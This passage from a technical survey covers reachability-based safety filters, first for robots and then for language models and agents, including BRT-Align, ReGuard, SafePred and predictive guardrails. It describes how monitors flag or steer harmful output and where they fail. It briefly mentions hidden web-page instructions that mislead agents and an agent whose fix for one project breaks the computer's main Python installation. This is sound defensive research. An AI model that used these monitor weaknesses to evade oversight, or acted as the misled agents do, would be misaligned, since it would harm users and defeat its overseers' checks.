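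The cap $q_{\max}$ keeps the search near latent states that could correspond to real situations. On the slippery patch, the prediction error rose sharply, $\bar V$ fell, and the avoiding policy steered the car away in time.

Their theorem bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for their simulated robot arm, this happens on at most a fraction $0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T$ of the steps in a run of $T$ steps, with probability at least 95 per cent. The bound is 47 per cent for a run of 100 steps and about 30 per cent for a very long run. The theorem compares two latent states and does not bound the number of failures in the world. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may stop being true once the filter intervenes.

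In their hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. For each of three conditions, they replayed 20 failed and 20 successful runs with each of four filters, 480 runs in all. When the arm jerked the tomato out, the new filter and the uncertainty-aware one prevented many of the failures, while the other two prevented few. When the world model received images ten steps (two thirds of a second) late, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one.

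In a simulation with deliberate mismatches between the world model and the observations, the uncertainty-aware filter had the fewest failures. However, it often left the arm stalled in states it treated as unfamiliar, and it completed fewer tasks than the new filter.

Because the new filter reacts to errors that have already occurred, it may respond too late if the car starts to slip at the edge of the basin. It also treats the encoder's output as correct, so it cannot detect anything the encoder leaves out.

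### When two situations share a latent state

Suppose a ball rolls through a maze towards a block, and the encoder records the ball's position and speed but not the block. The latent state is then the same with or without the block, even though a push that is safe without it causes a collision with it. Any filter that reads only the latent state and the action must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. A better classifier or value function cannot fix this, but a second encoder can if the images show the difference. An encoder that receives only images cannot distinguish states that produce identical images.

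Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how many safe actions a filter has to reject for this reason. They use logged transitions, each labelled with what actually followed. A transition is a *hazard* if the system fails during the action or afterwards, while a fallback policy (here, braking) is in control. The labels therefore describe the failure region of the fallback, not the capture basin.

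Latent states from a neural encoder almost never repeat exactly, so Mootz and colleagues group transitions with similar latent states and similar actions into *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards, the overlap is

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\; b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no logged hazard must refuse every cell with $b_j \ge 1$, along with all $a_j$ safe transitions in that cell. It therefore refuses at least a share $D_0$ of the safe transitions, and exactly $D_0$ if it refuses only these cells.

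For example, suppose three cells contain 60, 30 and 10 safe transitions and 0, 1 and 19 hazards, respectively. The overlap is 40 per cent. If the filter could accept the hazard in the second cell, it would refuse only 10 per cent of the safe transitions, so a single hazard can change the overlap a lot.

The overlap also depends on cell size. If every transition has its own cell, the overlap is zero for any encoder, however poor, so overlaps are comparable only at similar cell sizes. The result also does not apply to a trained classifier, which can treat two transitions in the same cell differently.

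### Three places to use the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three existing designs in a simulated maze with one randomly placed block. The first trains a classifier on the latent state of a world model trained without safety labels. The second adds the labels to the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the labels alone.

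They calibrated each filter to accept about 2 per cent of hazards. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and a hazard in the other.

| Latent state used by the filter | Overlap | Scene pairs judged correctly | All hazards accepted | Hazards due to the block accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
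| World model without labels | 96–97% | 0% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model with labels | 94–96% | 10% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 86% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The first encoder received images of the block, but its latent state hardly changed when the block moved. Adding the labels to the world model's training helped little. With twice as many latent cells, the overlaps fell to about 85, 80 and 37 per cent, and the separate encoder still did best.

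The calibration result applies to real outcomes in the maze, not imagined ones, but it is an average over all hazards. The filter without labels met the 2 per cent target even though it accepted 15 per cent of the hazards that the block caused, because the walls caused most of the other hazards.

The share of safe actions refused also depends on how well the classifier learns. The same kind of classifier refused 25.9 per cent of safe actions when given the true state, including the block's position. That is more than it refused with the separate encoder, even though the true state contains all the relevant information.

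The researchers then let a planner steer the ball, with each filter checking its actions. A goal was reachable in 109 of the 150 episodes:

| Filter | Reachable goals reached | Episodes ending at a wall | Episodes ending at the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| True state | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| World model without labels | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| World model with labels | 32% | 0% | 1% |
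| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter, but it hit walls more often than with the other filters. The calibration guarantee does not cover these runs, because the calibration data came from random actions, while the planner selects its actions. The comparison also covers only one maze and one type of world model.

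### New failure sets and new robots

All these filters have a fixed failure set. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose one during operation by supplying an image of the situation to avoid. A latent state $z$ counts as a failure if it is similar enough to $z_c$, the latent state of that image. During training, random images from the recordings serve as the forbidden situation, so a single value function $V(z; z_c)$ covers many failure sets.

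On the simulated car, the method classified 8.2 per cent of doomed states as safe, averaged over 50 different constraint images. A latent filter trained for a single failure set misclassified 4.1 per cent on that set. The similarity measure has to be learned from labelled positions, because with the world model's raw latent states the method's rate was 48 per cent. When a real robot arm swept sweets across a table, the method kept the sweets out of newly chosen regions more reliably than three filters with fixed regions. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the user's image resembles those in the recordings. They calibrate the similarity measure, but not the learned value function used to decide whether to intervene.

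*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains one filter for several two-armed robots and tests it on a robot left out of training. Unlike the filters above, this one learns from simulator runs with true distances to the obstacle. It uses a latent description of the scene and of each robot's joints and links, but no imagined runs. Across five tasks, the robots hit the obstacle in 64.1 per cent of runs without the filter, 39.8 per cent with a filter trained on the same robot, and 49.8 per cent with a filter trained only on other robots. On one of the five robots, the filter trained on the other four raised the collision rate from 51.6 to 56.0 per cent.

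## Reachability for language models and the agents built on them

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects what it writes next. Researchers have therefore begun to treat text generation as a system that moves through states, some of which lead to harmful text. The same approach applies to *agents*, programs in which a language model also takes actions such as buying goods or changing files.

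### Text generation as a controlled system

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) describes its method, BRT-Align, as the first to apply reachability analysis to the safety of language models. The exact state of a generating model is its *key-value cache*, the numbers it stores for every token so far. Because the cache grows with each token, Karnik and Bansal instead use a fixed-length vector $z_t$, the model's internal representation of the latest token at layer 20. The first state is the representation of the prompt.

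The action is a vector $u_t$ that a controller adds to this representation, so the dynamics are

$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t + u_t)$$

The model always picks the most likely token (*greedy decoding*), which removes randomness. Token selection is therefore part of the dynamics, and the controller can only shift the model's internal state.

A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets defines the failure set. The safety margin is $l = 0.5 - c$, where $c$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the text so far being offensive.

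Karnik and Bansal train the value function in two ways. The first uses the safety Bellman equation with the averaging discount, applied to recorded responses:

$$V(z_t) = (1-\gamma)\,l(z_t) + \gamma \min\{\,l(z_t),\; V(z_{t+1})\,\}$$

At the last token, $V$ equals $l$. With their $\gamma$ of 0.99, the discount can hide offensive text more than about 69 tokens ahead, as in the earlier example where the margin jumps from +1 to −1.

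The second method trains the network to predict, from every token of a response, the classifier's score for the finished text. This corresponds to a backward reachable set rather than a tube. It uses no discount, but it can miss a response that is offensive halfway through if later text brings the score back down.

The monitor raises an alarm when $V(z_t) \le 0$. A system could then stop generating or call a person. The steering rule leaves the model alone while $V$ is above a threshold $\alpha$. Otherwise it tries random shifts of length up to $R$ and applies the one with the highest value:

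$$u_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } V(z_t) > \alpha \\ \arg\max_{\|u\| \le R} V(z_t + u) & \text{if } V(z_t) \le \alpha \end{cases}$$

### How well the monitor predicts offensive text

The experiments cover five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. Training used prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of about 301,000 prompts in 14 categories of harm. The tests used separate BeaverTails prompts and two datasets absent from training, RealToxicity and UltraSafety.

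For Llama 2, the version trained with the Bellman equation detected 98.5 per cent of the responses that ended up offensive and correctly passed 75.0 per cent of the others. The version trained on final scores detected 96.0 per cent and passed 84.0 per cent. Two earlier methods did much worse. SAP, which encloses safe text in a region of the model's internal space, flagged almost every response, while RE-Control, which also learns a value function, flagged almost none.

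Only about 14 per cent of Llama 2's responses to the BeaverTails test prompts were offensive, so false alarms can still outnumber correct ones. At that rate, the figures above imply that about six in ten alarms from the Bellman version would be false, and about half of those from the other version. Some of these false alarms may be correct in the sense of a tube, which counts failure at any point in the response, because the test judges only the finished text.

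Karnik and Bansal report that the Bellman version warns 7 to 10 tokens in advance on average. Their table, however, gives the position of the first alarm rather than how far in advance it came. That position ranges from token 7 to token 12 across the five models, compared with 10 to 29 for the other version. An early position alone is weak evidence of advance warning, since a monitor that flagged every response at its first token would get the best score.

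An early alarm may also reflect the prompt more than the coming text. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi examine when a readout of a model's internal state identifies a harmful action before the model generates it, and when it only describes the prompt or the text so far. They report negative results for three methods across three model families. They did not test BRT-Align, but the same question applies to alarms it raises in the first few tokens.

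### What steering changes

The next table shows how often each method turned an offensive response into an inoffensive one, averaged over the three datasets. The last two columns give the share of responses that were offensive across all prompts, from a single training run. In this table, BRT-Align means the Bellman version.

| Model | SAP | RE-Control | BRT-Align | Offensive overall, unsteered | Offensive overall, BRT-Align |
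|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7% | 33.4% | 84.8% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 19.0% | 48.4% | 73.1% | 9.9% | 4.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 21.6% | 38.0% | 69.4% | 7.5% | 3.4% |
| Falcon 7B | 29.9% | 16.9% | 54.0% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3% | 40.4% | 67.4% | 1.9% | 1.7% |

BRT-Align corrected two thirds of gpt-oss-20b's offensive responses, but the overall share of responses that were offensive hardly fell, possibly because steering also made some inoffensive responses offensive. A test restricted to offensive responses cannot detect this effect.

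BRT-Align was faster than both earlier methods, taking 0.8 to 2.4 seconds per response compared with 1.6 to 2.7 for SAP and 3.0 to 11.7 for RE-Control. Its responses were less coherent than SAP's. For example, one steered response asks readers to imagine themselves in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm". Coherence, measured by the similarity between the representations of prompt and response, was 0.47 for Qwen2 and 0.42 for Ministral, compared with 0.56 and 0.55 under SAP.

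For Qwen2, steering can replace the original state almost entirely, because the chosen radius $R$ is 100 and the longest layer-20 vector has a length of 80. The value network may not have been trained on states like the shifted ones, and picking the highest of many noisy estimates tends to select states whose value it overestimates. Karnik and Bansal also chose $R$ and $\alpha$ using the BeaverTails test set, which makes the results on that dataset less independent.

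The same classifier labels the training data and scores the results, so if it misses a kind of harm, the monitor learns to miss it too and the evaluation doesn't reveal the error. UltraSafety's prompts were written to obtain harmful instructions, but the classifier rated at least 96 per cent of every unsteered model's responses to them as inoffensive. Polite answers with dangerous content would pass this test. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that their experiments cover only offensive language and leave other harms to later work.

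### Whether the flagged text was unavoidable

Karnik and Bansal define their tube as the states from which the text becomes harmful under every allowed intervention, and write that a value of zero or less means "a harmful completion is inevitable". But their training equation has no maximum over interventions, so it estimates what happens when nobody intervenes. The learned set is therefore the failure region of the greedy model instead of the capture basin.

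Their steering results show the difference. For Llama 2 and Ministral, they set $\alpha$ to zero, so the controller intervened only after the network had classified the harmful ending as inevitable. The classifier rated the steered text inoffensive in 73 per cent (Llama 2) and 69 per cent (Ministral) of the responses that would otherwise have been offensive. If those ratings are right, the models could still have avoided failure from those states. Failure may have been avoidable in the remaining responses too, because the controller tried only some of the possible shifts.

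The state also leaves out most of the cache. Two conversations can have nearly the same representation of the latest token but different earlier text, and therefore different continuations. As with the latent states of robots, a value function that takes only this vector as input cannot distinguish them. The safety margin has the same problem, because the classifier takes the whole text as input while the network takes only $z_t$.

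### When stopping is not enough

The claim of inevitability has a further problem, which follows from the definitions alone. A language model can normally end its response at any token. If the failure set contains only offensive text, a response that stops before the first offensive word never enters it. The policy "stop now" therefore avoids failure from every state outside the failure set, so the capture basin is just the failure set and the maximum delay $H^*$ is zero.

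Failure can be unavoidable from a state outside the failure set if the system is not allowed to stop, for example because it has to answer and silence counts as a failure. It can also be unavoidable when actions have effects outside the text. Suppose an agent has started a program that will delete a folder in ten minutes, and it cannot cancel the program. The folder still exists, but ending the conversation will not save it, so the agent is already in the capture basin. A similar case is an agent that has ordered a payment it cannot recall.

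*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that refusing to act is not always safe. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, refusing to give another command can cause a crash.

### A safety value for an agent's actions

Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard, a safety filter for such agents. It calculates the margin from outcomes in the world, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget, rather than from the wording of the output. Its value function includes the maximum over policies that BRT-Align leaves out, and depends only on the agent's internal description of the world, which is based on the text the agent has received. The exact solution would give the capture basin for an agent that knows only that text. In practice, ReGuard trains a one-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning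 in a simulator. Its equation uses the averaging discount and the average over possible next states, so it can underestimate late or rare failures.

In one of their tests, an online shopping task, the agent can remove at most five items from a cart before checkout, when the total must be below $50. Doing nothing leaves the user with the original cart, so the task has doomed states that we can identify by hand. Suppose two removals are left and the cart holds items worth $40, $30, $20, $10 and $10. Removing the two most expensive items leaves $40. If the agent removes a $10 item first, its last removal can lower the total only to $60, so the first removal reduces the total but puts the agent in a doomed state.

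ReGuard kept the cart within budget from seven of eight starting positions. GPT-4o, a much larger model without safety training for this task, did the same, while three small Llama models succeeded from four or five. Eight starting positions provide only weak evidence for ranking the methods.

The driving test was larger. At each step, the agent read a text description of a car's position and the obstacles around it, and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight.

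| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's judgment of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

ReGuard erred mostly by approving actions it should have rejected. It approved 44 per cent of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed, and rejected only 1 per cent of the actions after which the best recovery policy could have kept the car safe.

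Pandya and colleagues also tested a guardrail that predicts only whether the next action will cause a failure. Combining it with a good recovery policy did not substantially improve the success rate, because the guardrail triggered after the car had entered states from which it could no longer recover. The same guardrail had the lowest failure rate when it stopped the simulation instead, but a real car would have kept moving.

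In a third test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by another language model, and intervened only when it judged the driver's intended action unsafe. The share of successful drives rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent, and from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent with a driver who followed only advice that sounded urgent. ReGuard received the correct steering direction from the filter with the true state, so this test measures whether it could phrase the advice persuasively.

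The method needs a simulator that reports reliably whether an outcome was safe. Pandya and colleagues note that many tasks for agents have none.

### Predicting consequences in words

When no simulator is available, a language model can serve as the world model. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check the actions of agents that operate a computer. In the paper's example, an agent changes the computer's main Python installation to make a project run. The project then runs, but other programs that depend on the old version break, and repairing the damage may require reinstalling the system.

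Before each action, SafePred gives the world model the screen's contents, the proposed action, the recent steps, the agent's plan and a list of safety rules. The world model describes the next screen and the likely long-term effects, and lists the rules the action would violate. A fixed formula turns these violations into a risk score. If every proposed action scores too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and tries again.

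SafePred's long-term prediction is a single judgment in words, with no bound on its error. SafePred does not simulate a sequence of future screens because Chen and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable, since errors accumulate and an attacker can change the environment at any step.

Chen and colleagues report that, with SafePred, over 97.6 per cent of behaviour was safe on two benchmarks, and that the agent's task performance on one of them, WASP, was up to 21.4 per cent better than with guardrails that look only at the present. WASP tests whether hidden instructions on web pages can mislead an agent. Chen and colleagues classify all its attacks as short-term risks, so the WASP result is not evidence that SafePred predicts delayed harm.

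Other methods do not use long-term prediction. Before each tool call runs, *ToolSafe* (2026) judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is linked to a third-party attack, and whether the call itself is safe. *BarrierSteer* (2026) shifts a model's internal state when that state leaves a learned safe region, using only the most recent change in the state. Neither checks whether a state that is acceptable now still has a safe continuation.

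### A test of predictive guardrails

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether predicting the consequences of actions helps agents. They compared agents without predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction, and agents whose actions had to pass a gate based on one. The table compares the agents without predictions with the gated agents. The first four columns of results are scores out of 100 on office-type workflows, and the last two give the share of simulated household tasks completed with confirmed safety.

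| Model | Safety, none | Safety, gate | Completion, none | Completion, gate | Safe household tasks, none | Safe household tasks, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

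The gate improved the safety score of all four models on the workflows, but it helped only one of them on household tasks. It used 6.3 times as many tokens on the workflows and 3.2 times as many on household tasks. Predictions that the agent could request and was free to ignore changed the workflow safety score by between −3.4 and +2.6 points.

Predictions also became less reliable further ahead. Zhao and colleagues asked models to predict, from recorded runs, whether the current action or one up to five steps later would break a rule. Several models detected far fewer risky actions when those actions came later than the current one, though their overall accuracy stayed about the same. Most actions are harmless, so a model can be right most of the time while missing the risky ones.

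Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions to see whether agents used their content. With Qwen3.5, replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points and lowered completion by 10.5. They interpret such results as a sign that agents do not use predictions faithfully. However, four of the five alterations did not change the judgment of whether an action was risky, so the gate could still block the same actions.

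The fifth reversed that judgment, so the gate tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones. The safety score rose to 90.1, but completion fell to 13.7. The safety score deducts points for violations, so an agent that gets little done can still score well.

Finally, they replaced the prediction with a trial run of each action in a copy of the environment. This is one-step lookahead with a nearly exact model, but the safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with ordinary predictions. A trial run of a single action cannot show whether the agent will break a rule several steps later.

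### Lookahead in conversations

Some harms develop over a whole conversation. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, therefore argue that guardrails should look ahead as robots do. In their example, a user tells a mental-health support agent that nobody would care if they disappeared. A guardrail that checks only the agent's next reply may accept a kind-sounding suggestion to get some rest. A guardrail that looks ahead could use a second language model to simulate the user's likely answers. If the simulated user often moves closer to self-harm, the guardrail would reject the reply and start a crisis procedure instead.

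Ramnauth and colleagues have so far only proposed this. Their existing system, the Grounded Observer, compares each draft reply with a set of rules and can ask for a new one. They have used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming students in schools, but without simulated continuations.

Their formal definition of safety is also weaker than membership in the viability kernel. They call a state safe if it is acceptable under the rules, and allow an action if it leads to an acceptable state whatever else happens. An agent that takes only allowed actions can still reach an acceptable state from which every further action breaks a rule. To prevent this, the filter would have to require that the next state lie in the viability kernel, which is much harder to compute.

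The four main approaches here do not agree on the basic ingredients:

| Approach | State | Action | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRT-Align | Internal representation of the latest token | A shift of that representation | Text that a classifier rates offensive |
| ReGuard | Text describing the world and recent actions | Text that leads to an action in the world | A measured outcome, such as a collision |
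| SafePred | Screen contents, recent steps and plan | An operation on a computer | A violated written rule |
| Ramnauth and colleagues | Dialogue history, model internals and tools | A token, a tool call or a plan | A violated rule of behaviour |

A basin computed with one choice of state and actions doesn't apply to another. The set of possible actions is also too large to search exhaustively, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{100}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens. Sampling a few replies may find one that leads to a safe continuation, but it cannot establish that none exists.

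The user acts as a disturbance, and nobody has stated bounds on what a user may do. If the failure set includes users harming themselves, and the worst-case user does so no matter what the agent says, then every conversation is in the capture basin. A probability model of users would avoid this problem, but its predictions would be least certain for unusual users, who may need the most protection.

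Labels on single replies can miss harm that builds up gradually. Ramnauth and colleagues describe a tutor whose corrections are each reasonable but together discourage the student. They propose keeping a running score $n_t$ of negative remarks and using $n_{\max} - n_t$ as a safety margin. This makes the accumulated harm part of the state, so reachability methods can handle it. Someone still has to decide which remarks count and where to set $n_{\max}$, and the right limit may differ between students.
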